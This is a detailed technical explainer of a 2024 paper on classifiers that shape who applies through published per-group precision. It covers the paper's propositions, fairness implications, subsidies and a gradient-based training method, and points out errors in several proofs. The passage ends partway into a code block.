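# Classification Under Strategic Self-Selection: Horowitz, Sommer, Koren and Rosenfeld on who applies when a classifier screens

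## How candidates decide whether to apply

Employers, universities and lenders often screen people with a classifier, a program that learns from past cases to predict a yes-or-no label such as "qualified" or "unqualified". Standard training looks for the classifier that makes the fewest mistakes on a sample of past cases, assuming that future cases will come from the same population. That assumption can fail because people respond to how they are judged, and some may choose not to apply. In *Classification Under Strategic Self-Selection*, Horowitz, Sommer and colleagues (2024) study this self-selection, in which people's choices about whether to apply determine whom the classifier screens.

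Guy Horowitz, Yonatan Sommer and Nir Rosenfeld worked on the paper at the Technion in Haifa, and Moran Koren worked on it at Ben-Gurion University. They presented it at the International Conference on Machine Learning in Vienna in July 2024. The paper combines strategic classification, a branch of machine learning in which Rosenfeld has published regularly since 2021, with an economic model of hiring from Koren's earlier work.

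### From altering features to staying away

Strategic classification is the problem of learning a classifier when the people it classifies respond to it in their own interest. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) describes it as a game between two players, Jury and Contestant. Jury publishes a classifier, and Contestant can then change its input features at some cost. Jury wants the classification of the changed features to match the true label of the original ones, while Contestant wants to be accepted at the lowest cost. The paper gives the example of a school that predicts a pupil's success from the number of books in the family's home. The two are correlated, but books are cheap, and parents who know that the number matters can buy books that nobody reads. In the formal game, acceptance is worth +1 to Contestant and rejection −1, so a Contestant who would otherwise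 be rejected will change the features if acceptance can be secured at a cost below 2. Jury knows these costs and can choose a classifier that performs well after the changes.

Later work has relaxed many of this game's assumptions but has mostly kept users' action the same: they modify their features. Hikri and Rosenfeld (2026), in *Ambiguous Strategic Classification*, still describe the standard setting as one in which users know the classifier exactly and modify their features when the gain exceeds the cost. Their own model lets the firm reveal only a range of possible classifiers. Horowitz and colleagues hold the features fixed, and their candidates choose only whether to apply. All these candidates know about the classifier is a single published number for their group.

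The change can affect fairness as well as accuracy. Rosenfeld and Xu (2025), in *Welfare as a Guiding Principle for Machine Learning*, point out that even if a school's predictions formally treat two groups equally, that equality can fail in practice if minority group members see no reason to apply.

Economists have studied self-selection for decades, and the closest forerunner is the hiring game in *The Gatekeeper Effect* (2023) by Koren, who also co-wrote this paper. In that game, a candidate may or may not suit a job, and nobody knows for certain. The candidate has a private signal of some strength and decides whether to apply. A gatekeeper then receives a separate signal, correct with probability q, and either rejects the applicant or sends them on to a test. Only applicants who reach the test pay for it. Well-suited applicants always pass, and poorly suited ones sometimes do.

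Adding the gatekeeper makes applying less risky, since it stops many of the people who would have paid for the test and failed. Some candidates with weak private signals therefore apply, though they would not have if everyone had to take the test. A candidate applies when the odds of being suited, judged on the private signal alone, reach a threshold. The gatekeeper multiplies that threshold by (1 − q)/q, where q is the probability that the gatekeeper is right. Suppose that a candidate needs even odds without a gatekeeper. A gatekeeper that is right 80% of the time multiplies the threshold by 0.2/0.8, or one quarter, so a candidate whose signal implies a 20% chance of being suited will now apply. Koren's first theorem is therefore that the more accurate the gatekeeper, the lower the average quality of the applicants, as measured by their own signals.

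Whether the gatekeeper harms the hiring process as a whole depends on how accurate it is. Koren measures "correctness", the probability that the process hires a suitable candidate or rejects an unsuitable one, and proves that a sufficiently accurate gatekeeper always raises it. A gatekeeper barely better than a coin toss lowers correctness if most of the people hired without it would have been suitable, and raises it if most would have been unsuitable. In another version of the model, two candidates compete for one job, and the gatekeeper judges one of them less accurately. Under certain conditions, that candidate becomes more hesitant to apply as the gatekeeper gets better at judging the rival, so biased screening can perpetuate the underrepresentation that caused the bias.

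Self-selection can also separate good candidates from bad ones. In *Classification with Few Tests through Self-Selection*, Zhang, Cheng and Conitzer (2021) consider candidates who know whether they are "good" or "bad" and can pay to take a test as often as they like. They show that a candidate does best either to take no test or to continue until accepted, because money already spent can't be recovered and the candidate's prospects never get worse. Suppose the institution sets a pass mark that good candidates reach on half of their attempts and bad candidates on a quarter, so that they need two and four attempts on average. If acceptance is worth 1 and each attempt costs 0.3, a good candidate expects to pay 0.6 and persists, while a bad candidate would expect to pay 1.2 and never starts. Zhang and colleagues prove that an institution that can set the price of a test can sort the two types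 perfectly whenever their results follow different distributions, however slight the difference.

That sorting requires people to know their own type, or at least something about it in Koren's case. In the model of Horowitz and colleagues, candidates know their own features but not whether they are qualified or whether the classifier will pass them. The model assumes that they have no private information that tells them more than the published figure for their group does. Almost everything distinctive about the results comes from this assumption.

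### The application rule

A firm first trains a classifier f on past data, where each candidate has features x and a label y, equal to 1 for qualified and 0 for unqualified. The firm then publishes statistics about the classifier, either as a service or because a regulator requires it, or an auditor or newspaper publishes them. Candidates read the figure for their group and decide whether to apply. The classifier screens those who apply, and its prediction, ŷ = f(x), is 1 for a pass and 0 for a rejection. Anyone who passes takes a costly test, such as a trial period, which reveals y without error, and the firm hires everyone who proves qualified. There is no limit on places, so candidates do not compete with one another.

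A group, written z, consists of the candidates who share certain categorical features, for instance the same occupation. The classifier may use other information as well, including some that does not exist until a person applies. In an academic search, a letter of recommendation is of this kind. For each group the public learns the classifier's precision,

prc_z = P(y = 1 | ŷ = 1, z),

the share of the group's members passed by the classifier who are in fact qualified. The firm computes it on its training data.

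Being hired is worth 1 to a candidate, and the test costs c, a number between 0 and 1. Writing a = 1 for applying and a = 0 for staying away, the candidate's utility is

u = a · ŷ · (y − c).

Someone who stays away gets 0, and so does an applicant whom the classifier rejects. An applicant who passes screening and turns out to be qualified gains 1 − c, and one who turns out to be unqualified loses c. Since candidates know neither ŷ nor y, they weigh these outcomes by how often each occurs in their group. The expected utility of applying is

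(1 − c) · P(y = 1, ŷ = 1 | z) − c · P(y = 0, ŷ = 1 | z).

Collecting the terms in c leaves P(y = 1, ŷ = 1 | z) − c · P(ŷ = 1 | z). The first of these probabilities equals the group's pass rate times its precision, so the whole expression becomes

P(ŷ = 1 | z) · (prc_z − c).

If the classifier passes anyone in the group, the pass rate is positive and doesn't affect the sign of a candidate's expected gain from applying. A candidate therefore applies exactly when the group's precision, prc_z, is at least the test cost, c (Proposition 1). This is why publishing precision alone is enough. With a test cost of 0.7, a group with precision 0.8 applies even if the classifier passes only one member in a hundred, because the other ninety-nine lose nothing by applying.

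The simplicity of the rule depends on applying being free. If the application itself costs an amount k, in fees or in time, the condition becomes

P(ŷ = 1 | z) · (prc_z − c) ≥ k,

and the pass rate matters too. Keep the test cost at 0.7 and set k at 0.03. A group with precision 0.9 and a pass rate of 10% expects 0.02 before the fee and stays away. Another with precision 0.8 and a pass rate of 40% expects 0.04 and applies. The group with the lower precision is now the one that comes forward, and candidates who saw only the precision figures could not work this out. *Selection Procedures in Competitive Admission* (2025), an economic model of two firms that choose how to select, does put a cost on the application. Its candidates, who know their own productivity, look at both procedures and then apply to only one firm.

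### The population that results

Every member of a group sees the same precision and faces the same test cost, so every member makes the same decision. Whole groups enter or leave. Horowitz and colleagues call the population that remains the induced distribution of the classifier f and define it as

p^f(x, y) = p(x, y)/A for candidates who apply, and 0 for everyone else,

where p is the original distribution of candidates and A the share of them who apply. Dividing by A only makes the probabilities add up to 1 again.

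The shift therefore changes the mix of groups among applicants but leaves the distribution within each applying group unchanged. In the game of Hardt and colleagues, candidates change their features, and in Koren's model the candidates with the weakest signals drop out, which changes the make-up of those who stay. Here, the people who apply are representative of their group, so the group's published precision remains correct, apart from sampling error, after its members have acted on it.

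Induced accuracy, the classifier's accuracy on its own applicants, is then the average of its accuracy on each group that applies, weighted by group size. Suppose two groups make up 60% and 40% of candidates, and a classifier is right about 90% of the first and 80% of the second. If both apply, its induced accuracy is 86%. If only the first applies, it rises to 90%, although no prediction has changed. In the standard game, by contrast, the best attainable accuracy is the same whether or not people alter their features, according to a result Hikri and Rosenfeld cite.

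The firm's aim in the model is to find, within some class F of classifiers, the one with the lowest error on the population that it induces:

minimise over f in F: P(y ≠ f(x)), with (x, y) drawn from p^f.

The classifier appears twice in the objective, once in the predictions and once in the distribution. Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, survey a wide family of such problems, in which deploying a model changes the data it will be used on. They distinguish two targets. A model is performatively stable if no other model would do better on the data it has induced, and a firm that keeps retraining on its latest applicants may settle on such a model. A model is performatively optimal if it does better on the data it induces than any other model does on the data that model induces. The objective above requires an optimal model, which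 is more demanding, since a stable classifier may have attracted a mix of groups on which even the best predictions are poor. Finding an optimal model is usually hard because the firm does not know how people will react. Here, a firm that knows the test cost c can predict who would apply under any classifier by computing each group's precision from the training data and comparing it with c.

### Precision, benefit and accuracy

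Candidates look at precision when deciding whether to apply. Higher precision is better for them if the pass rate is fixed (Proposition 2), as the formula P(ŷ = 1 | z) · (prc_z − c) shows, but not always if the pass rate changes too. The paper proves the second point (Proposition 3) with an example of fifteen people, ten of them qualified, who face a test cost of 0.5.

| | Qualified people passed | Unqualified people passed | Precision | Pass rate | Expected utility |
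|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First classifier | 7 of 10 | 3 of 5 | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.133 |
| Second classifier | 10 of 10 | 5 of 5 | 0.67 | 1.00 | 0.167 |

The group applies in both cases. The second classifier passes everyone, so its precision is the share of qualified people in the group. Compared with the first classifier, it passes two more unqualified people, who will fail the test and lose 0.5 each, and three more qualified people, who gain 0.5 each. Candidates can use precision to decide whether applying is worthwhile, but not to work out how much they stand to gain.

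The firm, for its part, wants accuracy. How far accuracy settles the candidates' decision depends on the test cost and on the group's base rate μ_z, the share of its members who are qualified. With acc_z for the classifier's accuracy on the group, Proposition 4 gives two bounds:

- if acc_z < 1 − μ_z · max{1, 1/c − 1}, the group stays away;
- if acc_z ≥ 1 − μ_z · min{1, 1/c − 1}, the group applies.

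If 24% of a group is qualified, the base rate in one of the paper's two datasets, and the test cost c is 0.7, then 1/c − 1 is about 0.43. The first bound is 1 − 0.24, or 76%, and the second is 1 − 0.24 × 0.43, or about 89.7%. The group does not apply if accuracy is below 76%, applies if it is at least about 89.7%, and may do either in between.

The lower bound is the accuracy of a classifier that rejects everyone, which is right about the 76% who are unqualified. A less accurate classifier must pass more unqualified people than qualified ones, so its precision is below one half and cannot reach 0.7. The upper bound comes from the worst case for precision, in which the classifier's only errors are passing unqualified people. If it passes all 24% who are qualified and wrongly passes another 10.3%, its precision is 24/34.3, which is 0.7. With fewer errors than that, precision stays above the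 test cost whatever kind of errors the classifier makes.

The lower a group's base rate, the more accurate the classifier must be before the group is sure to apply. For a group in which only 12% are qualified, the bounds rise to 88% and about 94.9%. A cheaper test lowers the accuracy required. At a cost of 0.5, the two bounds coincide at 1 − μ_z, and accuracy alone determines whether the group applies.

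The formulas above follow the paper's main text. The proof in its appendix mistakenly includes the base rate inside the brackets as well, giving μ_z · (1/c − 1) instead of 1/c − 1. Consider 1,000 people, 240 of them qualified, and a test cost of 0.3. A classifier that passes all 240 and also 400 unqualified people is 60% accurate. Its precision is 240/640, or 0.375, so the group applies. Under the appendix formula, every group below 76% accuracy would stay away, whereas the main text puts the bound at 44%. The proof makes an algebra mistake, and its starting relation between accuracy, precision and base rate yields the main-text bounds when worked through correctly.

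Between the bounds, the decision depends on which mistakes the classifier makes. Suppose the test cost is again 0.7 and two classifiers are each 85% accurate on the same 1,000 people, so each makes 150 errors. The first passes 90 qualified people and no unqualified ones. All its errors are qualified people turned away, so its precision is 1 and the group applies. The second passes all 240 qualified people and 150 unqualified ones. Its precision is 240/390, or 0.615, which is below the test cost, so nobody applies. If the class F is flexible enough to contain both kinds of classifier, a firm can keep a group out or bring it in without changing the classifier's accuracy on that group.

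## How the classifier determines which groups apply

A firm can influence who applies without meaning to, and how much control it has depends on how it trains its classifier. Horowitz and colleagues compare three approaches. Naïve learning ignores self-selection. Semi-strategic learning trains the classifier the same way but then accounts for self-selection when setting the pass mark. Strategic learning accounts for self-selection throughout training.

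### Naïve learning

A naïve firm trains in the standard way and expects the same accuracy on future applicants. Its classifier still has a certain precision for each group, so it attracts some groups and deters others. Horowitz and colleagues simulate a population of two groups with a single informative feature. In both groups, the feature averages 0.5 among qualified people and −0.5 among unqualified people, with the same bell-shaped spread. One group is always half qualified, while the other has a base rate of 50%, 15% or 85%, depending on the case. The firm fits a logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of features into a probability, to 10,000 examples.

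The paper plots its results as curves. The percentages below are not in the paper, but they follow from its set-up if the spread is a standard deviation of 0.5 and the two groups are equally large.

| Base rate of the other group | Test cost | Who applies | Expected accuracy | Induced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.8 | Both groups | 84.1% | 84.1% |
| 15% | 0.8 | Only the half-qualified group | 87.4% | 84.1% |
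| 85% | 0.9 | Only the 85% group | 87.4% | 90.7% |

A group with a base rate of 15% is easy to classify, because rejecting most of its members is usually right. The classifier is about 91% accurate on this group, but its precision is only 0.76, below the test cost of 0.8, so the group doesn't apply and the firm is left with candidates who are harder to classify. If the other group instead has a base rate of 85% and the test cost rises to 0.9, the half-qualified group doesn't apply, because its precision is only 0.84, and the firm does better than it expected.

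In that last case, the naïve classifier is also the best one available. With the 15% group it is not, because a slightly higher pass mark would raise that group's precision to 0.8, and with both groups applying, induced accuracy would be about 87.2%.

### Semi-strategic learning

A semi-strategic firm looks for this kind of improvement. It trains a score φ(x) naïvely and passes everyone whose score exceeds a threshold τ, which it chooses to maximize accuracy on the people who would apply.

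One might expect a higher threshold always to mean higher precision. But raising the threshold slightly turns away the people who had only just passed, and precision rises only if they are less likely to be qualified than the people above them. Horowitz and colleagues call a score calibrated if, at every threshold,

P(y = 1 | φ(x) > τ) ≥ P(y = 1 | φ(x) = τ).

They prove that precision never falls as the threshold rises if and only if the score is calibrated (Lemma 1). The reason is visible in the slope of precision,

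prc′(τ) = [p(τ) / P(φ(x) > τ)] · [P(y = 1 | φ(x) > τ) − P(y = 1 | φ(x) = τ)],

where p(τ) is the density of candidates at score τ. The first bracket is positive, so the sign depends on the second.

This requirement is weaker than the usual one, under which 70% of the people with a score of 0.7 must be qualified. It even allows some people with higher scores to be less likely to be qualified. In one of the paper's examples, precision never falls even though the share of qualified people drops from 44% at the lowest score to 33% a third of the way up the scale, before climbing to 78% at the top.

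If the score is calibrated within every group, each group starts applying at the lowest threshold where its precision reaches the test cost c. The groups therefore join in a fixed order as the threshold rises, and a threshold that attracts one group also attracts every group that joins earlier (Corollary 3).

At the lowest threshold everyone passes, so a group's precision equals its base rate μ_z. A group with a base rate of at least c therefore applies at every threshold (Corollary 4). A firm that wants only such groups can stop screening. Horowitz and colleagues point out that this works against groups with low base rates, even though it looks like equal opportunity. Members of these groups need screening that filters out most of the people who would fail, because otherwise the test is too risky for them.

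A low base rate does not always put a group late in the order, however. By Bayes' rule,

prc_z = μ_z · P(ŷ = 1 | y = 1, z) / P(ŷ = 1 | z).

The fraction is the pass rate among the group's qualified members divided by the pass rate in the whole group. Suppose 20 people in a group of 100 are qualified, and the classifier passes 16 of them and 4 others. The fraction is 0.8/0.2, or 4, so precision is 0.8, four times the base rate of 0.2. In a simulation with ten groups and a test cost of 0.8, one group with a low base rate applied early, and two groups with similar base rates were far apart in the order in which groups applied. The score was not calibrated for every group, but most groups' precision rose fairly steadily and crossed the test cost at most once.

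The fixed order can prevent a semi-strategic firm from finding the best classifier. Horowitz and colleagues show this with a small group, 10% of candidates with a base rate of 0.3, and a large group, the other 90% with a base rate of 0.7. One feature separates qualified from unqualified people almost perfectly in the small group but is uninformative in the large one. Another is moderately informative in both. Ordinary training relies mainly on the second feature because it helps with most candidates. As the threshold rises, the large group therefore joins first, and the firm can't attract the small group without it. The best threshold attracts both groups and gives an induced accuracy of about 0.86.

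A classifier that uses only the other feature reaches an accuracy of about 0.99. It is nearly always right about the small group. In the large group it passes people more or less at random, so precision there stays at the base rate of 0.7, and any test cost above 0.7 keeps that group from applying. No threshold on the naïvely trained score can produce this outcome. The semi-strategic firm predicted its accuracy correctly, but it had committed to the wrong score before considering who would apply. Using the other feature raises accuracy, but nine in ten candidates no longer apply.

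### Strategic learning

A strategic firm can choose such a classifier directly. The firm also knows more than the candidates, because it can compare every prediction with the true labels in its past data.

Proposition 5 concerns linear classifiers, which add up weighted features and pass anyone whose total is high enough. If group membership is a feature, each group has its own offset, a constant added to its members' scores. According to the proposition, if every group's base rate is below the test cost, the best classifier attracts only one group. Induced accuracy is an average over the groups that apply, so it can't exceed the highest accuracy among them. The firm can therefore train a classifier for each group separately, subject to a precision of at least c, keep the most accurate one and use the offsets to exclude the other groups. The same argument covers any class of classifiers with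 group-specific offsets.

The firm can exclude a group in two ways, which the paper does not distinguish. If the firm sets the group's offset very high, the classifier would pass everyone in the group, so precision equals the base rate, and the group stays away if that rate is below c. If the firm sets the offset very low, nobody would pass, so precision is undefined (zero divided by zero) and a candidate gains nothing by either applying or staying away.

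The proof of Proposition 5 starts from the case where everyone passes, but then sets the offsets to minus infinity, so nobody passes. Elsewhere in the appendix, Horowitz and colleagues adopt the convention that a group with a pass rate of zero does not apply. Under that convention a firm could exclude any group, and the proposition would not need the condition that a group's base rate is below c. The condition matters if the firm has to publish an actual precision figure for every group, because it must then exclude a group by passing everyone.

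A firm can exclude groups even when accuracy is not its goal. Corollary 5 shows that a firm can take any classifier with group-specific offsets and exclude any set of groups with base rates below c without changing any decision about the remaining groups.

The second part of Proposition 5 covers populations in which some groups have base rates of at least c and so aren't deterred by a classifier that passes everyone. According to the proposition, the best classifier still attracts at most one of the groups with base rates below c. The proof relies on "the same reasoning as before", but that reasoning compares a mixture of groups with the best group applying alone, and the best group can't apply alone if another will apply regardless.

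A counterexample, which is not in the paper, has three groups and a test cost of 0.7. The largest group has 1,000 people, 70% of them qualified, and their features don't predict who is qualified. Precision is 0.7 whichever members pass, so the group applies, and the firm can do no better than pass everyone, which classifies 700 people correctly. The two smaller groups have 100 people each, half of them qualified, and the classifier can be 95% accurate on one and 94% accurate on the other. By the accuracy bounds in Proposition 4, either group applies if the classifier is at least 78.6% accurate on it, though the firm could deter the group by passing everyone in it.

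With only the large group applying, induced accuracy is 70%. If the firm also attracts the group it predicts with 95% accuracy, it is right about 795 of 1,100 applicants, or 72.3%. Adding the group with 94% accuracy brings this to 889 of 1,200, or 74.1%. The best classifier attracts both small groups, so the second part of the proposition is false as stated. Adding a group raises induced accuracy whenever the classifier is more accurate on that group than on the existing applicants as a whole. This does not affect the first part of the proposition, where the firm can exclude every group.

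### Statistical parity as a restraint

The firm's power comes from treating each group separately. Withholding group membership from the classifier may not be enough to prevent this, because other features can reveal it. Horowitz and colleagues therefore propose statistical parity, which requires the classifier to pass the same share of every group. They enforce it across all candidates in the training data, not just those who would apply, because otherwise a firm could satisfy it by driving away the groups for which it was hard to meet.

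Parity rules out the exclusion methods described above, because a firm that passes everyone or no one in one group would have to do the same in all of them. Under parity, if one group applies, so does every group with a higher base rate (Proposition 6). The firm could then choose only the lowest base rate at which groups apply.

The proof starts from the Bayes formula given earlier. Under parity the pass rate P(ŷ = 1 | z) is the same for every group, so the denominator no longer depends on z. The proof then treats the numerator, the pass rate among the group's qualified members, as equal across groups too. That gives

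prc_z = prc · μ_z / μ,

where prc and μ are the precision and base rate in the whole population. On this formula a higher base rate always means higher precision.

The step about qualified members does not follow from parity, which fixes how many people pass in each group but not which ones. In an example that is also not in the paper, two groups each have 100 people, 40 of whom pass, and the test cost is 0.7.

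| | Qualified | Qualified people passed | Unqualified people passed | Actual precision | Precision by the formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 50 | 20 | 20 | 0.50 | 0.78 |
| Group B | 40 | 36 | 4 | 0.90 | 0.62 |

Only group B applies, although its base rate is lower and the formula predicts that only group A would apply. The classifier passes 90% of the qualified people in group B and 40% of those in group A.

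The proposition holds if the pass rates among qualified people are also equal. Suppose the classifier still passes 40 people in each group, including 70% of the qualified people in each. It then passes 35 qualified people in group A and 28 in group B, so its precision is 0.875 in A and 0.70 in B, with the higher precision in the group with the higher base rate. Meeting both requirements is hard because the classifier would have to pass 10% of the unqualified people in group A and 20% of those in group B.

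Parity alone therefore restrains a firm less than Proposition 6 suggests, because the firm can comply and still deter a group with a high base rate by choosing badly among that group's members. The paper's page in the conference proceedings lists no correction to either proposition.

### Subsidies for groups that stay away

Parity does nothing to bring in a group whose precision is too low. For this, Horowitz and colleagues consider a social planner, such as a government, that pays part of the test cost for members of a chosen group. With a subsidy s_z, the group applies when

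prc_z ≥ c − s_z.

A group with a precision of 0.62 facing a test cost of 0.7 needs a subsidy of 0.08 to apply. This follows from the application rule alone, without Proposition 6.

The paper also expresses the subsidy as an increase in the group's base rate, from μ_z to μ_z + s_z · μ. Putting this into the formula prc · μ_z / μ adds prc · s_z to the group's precision, when it should add s_z. The base rate should have increased by s_z · μ / prc. This error understates the effect of subsidies. If precision in the whole population is 0.8, a subsidy of 0.08 counts as only 0.064, so a group that needs 0.08 appears to need 0.10.

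A subsidy that is just large enough for a group to apply may become too small if a strategic firm retrains its classifier. The firm will keep the group in the applicant pool only if doing so does not reduce the accuracy it could otherwise achieve. With a calibrated score, the planner can guarantee that the group applies by bringing the test cost below the group's base rate. For a base rate of 0.24 and a test cost of 0.7, that takes a subsidy of more than 0.46.

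### Classifiers that only look fair

Fairness audits usually compare how a classifier treats different groups. If the audit covers only applicants, the firm's influence over who applies can distort the result. Horowitz and colleagues warn that a classifier may look fair on its applicants by any reasonable measure only because it kept away the groups for which fairness would have been difficult to achieve. In the extreme case of Proposition 5, all applicants come from one group, so there is no other group to compare them with.

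A naïve classifier can also deter groups from applying, even if the firm doesn't intend it. The authors suggest that the same process might explain why firms' training data are biased in the first place. They stress that their conclusions depend on a simplified setting in which candidates act rationally.

Rosenfeld (2024) put the point more strongly in *Strategic ML*, a tutorial at the conference where the paper appeared. According to the slides, the paper's main result is that learning can "fully determine" who applies. Rosenfeld added that learning can create a "false appearance of fairness" by making applications too costly or risky for some people. If firms must publish a precision figure for every group, the paper does not prove that learning can fully determine who applies, because Corollary 5 covers only groups with base rates below the test cost.

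Rosenfeld and Xu make a more modest claim in the May 2026 version of their paper on welfare. They cite the work when criticising fairness research for paying too little attention to people's choices, such as whether to apply to a school. This claim depends only on the application rule, so the errors in Propositions 5 and 6 do not affect it.

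## How to train a classifier that anticipates self-selection

A strategic firm can use its past data to estimate the induced accuracy of any one classifier, but there are too many possible classifiers to try them all. Machine learning usually handles such searches by gradient descent. This method calculates how a tiny change in each of the classifier's parameters, the numbers that define it, would affect the error, then adjusts them all slightly to reduce the error. Horowitz and colleagues rewrite the firm's objective so that gradient descent can work on it.

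### Why the objective resists gradient descent

On past data, the firm's objective is

minimise over f in F: (1/m^f) · Σ_i a_i · ℓ(y_i, f(x_i)),

where a_i is 1 if candidate i would apply under the classifier f and 0 otherwise, m^f is the number who would apply, and ℓ is a loss that grows as predictions get worse. Standard training has the same form, with every a_i equal to 1.

The application decision a_i makes training difficult because it depends on the precision for the candidate's group, which depends on whom the classifier passes, and the classifier changes during training. The decisions to pass someone and to apply are also both yes or no. Suppose the test cost is 0.7 and the classifier passes 100 members of a group, 69 of them qualified. Precision is 0.69, so nobody applies. A tiny change in the parameters usually alters no predictions, so the gradient doesn't show that the group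 is close to applying. A larger change that turns away two of the unqualified people raises precision to 69/98, or about 0.704, and the whole group applies.

Levanon and Rosenfeld (2021) dealt with a similar obstacle in *Strategic Classification Made Practical*, where people alter their features. They replaced each person's abrupt response with a smooth approximation and differentiated through it. Horowitz and colleagues use the same idea for the decision to apply, which depends on the predictions for a whole group.

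Because of this dependence, the objective does not split into a separate term for each candidate. *Learning Classifiers That Induce Markets* (2025) addresses a similar problem, in which people buy features at prices that depend on everyone's demand. It smooths the prices so that the classifier can be trained with gradients.

### Smooth application decisions

The first step is to replace a_i with a number ã_i between 0 and 1. Dividing by the total gives each candidate a weight,

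w_i = ã_i / Σ_j ã_j,

and the new objective is

minimise over f in F: Σ_i w_i · ℓ(y_i, f(x_i)) + λ · R(f),

where R stands for penalties and λ sets their strength.

An ordinary sigmoid, the S-shaped function 1/(1 + e^(−r)), would be a poor choice for ã. With a test cost of 0.7, the difference between precision and cost can only range from −0.7 to 0.3, and over that range the sigmoid rises from 0.33 to just 0.57. Horowitz and colleagues design a function that covers the full range from 0 to 1. Their formula is easier to read in terms of odds:

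ã_z = 1 / (1 + ρ_z^(−T)), where ρ_z = [prc_z / (1 − prc_z)] / [c / (1 − c)].

Here ρ_z is the odds of precision divided by the odds of the test cost, and T is a temperature that controls how sharply ã rises. When precision equals the cost, ρ_z is 1 and ã is one half. With a cost of 0.7 and a temperature of 5, ã is about 0.94 at a precision of 0.8 and about 0.10 at a precision of 0.6. Lowering the temperature to 1 would reduce the 0.94 to 0.63. A higher temperature brings ã closer to a yes-or-no decision but makes it harder to optimise.

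The gradient now has two parts. One improves predictions while holding the weights fixed, and the other changes the weights. Geary, Gao and Gouk (2026), in *Non-Linear Strategic Classification Made Practical*, make the same division for feature changes and call the parts the direct and indirect derivatives. With the direct part alone, a firm would only be retraining on its current applicants. The indirect part lets it change who applies. If group z has n_z members and an average loss of L_z, and L is the weighted average loss over everyone, then a small increase in ã_z changes L at the rate

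n_z · (L_z − L) / Σ_j ã_j.

As with induced accuracy, attracting a group therefore helps when L_z is below L.

### Soft predictions and their bias

Precision itself still depends on yes-or-no predictions. The natural remedy is to replace each prediction ŷ with a soft prediction ỹ, obtained by putting the candidate's score through the ordinary sigmoid. Someone who passes comfortably might have a soft prediction of 0.9, and someone who only just fails might have 0.45. The soft version of precision is

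Σ y_i · ỹ_i / Σ ỹ_i,

with both sums over the group. *sigmoidF1* (2021) used the same kind of soft count to train classifiers for the F1 score, which combines precision with the share of positive cases found.

Horowitz and colleagues found that soft precision tends to be too low. A qualified person who passes adds 1 to the numerator of true precision but less than 1 to the numerator of soft precision. They expect the denominator to change only mildly, but it can add to the bias when most of a group fails. Suppose a classifier passes 200 of the 240 qualified people in a group of 1,000, along with 50 unqualified people, so its precision is 0.8. If everyone who passes has a soft prediction of 0.9 and everyone else has 0.1, the numerator falls from 200 to 184. The denominator rises from 250 to 300, because the 250 people who pass contribute 225 and the 750 who fail contribute 75. Soft precision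 is therefore 0.61.

In their experiments, the bias repeatedly grew as accuracy improved. This is the opposite of what a firm needs, because the groups the classifier predicts best then look as if they would not apply.

### Correcting the bias

The remedy is to subtract a correction from the bottom of the fraction:

corrected precision = Σ y_i · ỹ_i / (Σ ỹ_i − B), where B = (1/c) · Σ (y_i − c)(ŷ_i − ỹ_i).

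Consider a group of four people and a test cost of 0.65.

| Person | Qualified (y) | Hard prediction (ŷ) | Soft prediction (ỹ) | (y − c)(ŷ − ỹ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.070 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 0.7 | 0.105 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 0.6 | −0.260 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.195 |

Two of the three people who pass are qualified, so true precision is 0.667 and the group applies. Soft precision is 1.5/2.4, or 0.625, which would keep the group away. The last column adds up to 0.11, so B is 0.11/0.65, or about 0.169. Corrected precision is 1.5/2.231, or about 0.672, so the group applies, as it does under true precision.

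The corrected figure doesn't match true precision exactly, but it falls on the same side of the test cost. As long as the bottom of the fraction is positive, corrected precision is at least c when

Σ y_i · ỹ_i − c · Σ ỹ_i + c · B ≥ 0.

The first two terms equal Σ (y_i − c) · ỹ_i. By definition, c · B equals Σ (y_i − c) · ŷ_i − Σ (y_i − c) · ỹ_i. The soft predictions cancel, leaving

Σ (y_i − c) · ŷ_i ≥ 0,

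which is the condition for true precision to be at least c.

This argument requires B to be summed within the group. The paper prints the sum without that restriction, which would mix one group's errors into another's precision when there are several groups. One line of the appendix also has + B where the derivation needs − B, though the final formula is right.

The denominator is always positive if the test cost is at least one half and the hard and soft predictions come from the same scores. At lower costs, it can be negative. For example, if one qualified person in a group passes with a soft prediction of 0.6 and everyone else has a soft prediction near zero, then at a test cost of 0.3, B is about 0.93 and corrected precision is −1.8. Horowitz and colleagues clip corrected precision to between 0 and 1, so training would treat this group's precision as zero, although it is actually perfect.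 Their experiments use costs between 0.65 and 0.85, where this cannot happen.

### Holding the hard predictions fixed

The correction brings back the hard predictions that the soft ones replaced, so Horowitz and colleagues treat the hard predictions as constants when computing the gradient and update them after each step. They expect little distortion because few predictions flip in a single step, especially late in training.

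The formula for B also contains soft predictions, and the paper does not say whether these are held constant too. If the gradient passes through them, the soft predictions of unqualified people cancel out of corrected precision. In the example above, lowering person 3's soft prediction from 0.6 to 0.55 would leave corrected precision at 0.672, so the gradient would not reflect that rejecting this unqualified person raises precision. If all of B is held constant during the step, the same change raises corrected precision to 0.688, as it should.

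### The penalties and the safety margin

Dividing by the total in the weights creates another problem. Suppose two equally large groups have application values ã of 0.02 and 0.0002. Neither would apply, but the weights still add up to 1, with about 99% going to the first group. The objective could look excellent even though the firm had no applicants. Horowitz and colleagues therefore add the penalty

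R_app = −(1/K) · Σ_z log(max ỹ_i in group z) − log(max_z ã_z),

where K is the number of groups. The second term grows without limit as the largest application value approaches zero, which pushes at least one group to apply. The first does the same for the highest soft prediction in each group, so that the classifier passes someone in every group and precision is well defined. It therefore discourages the firm from excluding a group by rejecting all its members.

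For firms that must satisfy statistical parity, there is a second penalty, computed over all candidates,

R_par = (1/K) · Σ_z (average ỹ in group z − average ỹ overall)².

If two equally large groups have average soft predictions of 0.3 and 0.1, the penalty is 0.01 before it is multiplied by its coefficient. But equal averages don't guarantee equal pass rates. Everyone in one group might have a soft prediction of 0.4, while in another group 40% of people have predictions near 1 and the rest near 0. The two groups have the same average, but the classifier passes nobody in the first and 40% of the second.

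The last safeguard is to add a small margin ε to the test cost during training. A strategic firm has little reason to raise a group's precision far above the cost, so a slight drop on new data could stop the whole group from applying. Horowitz and colleagues set the margin at 0.02 for adult, a dataset of census records, and at 0.05 for bank, a dataset of bank marketing campaigns, where they had seen mild overfitting in who applied. The correction B should also use the raised cost, since it keeps precision on the correct side of only the cost in its formula.

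### The training procedure

With the whole of B held constant during each step, the procedure is:

```
c' = c + ε
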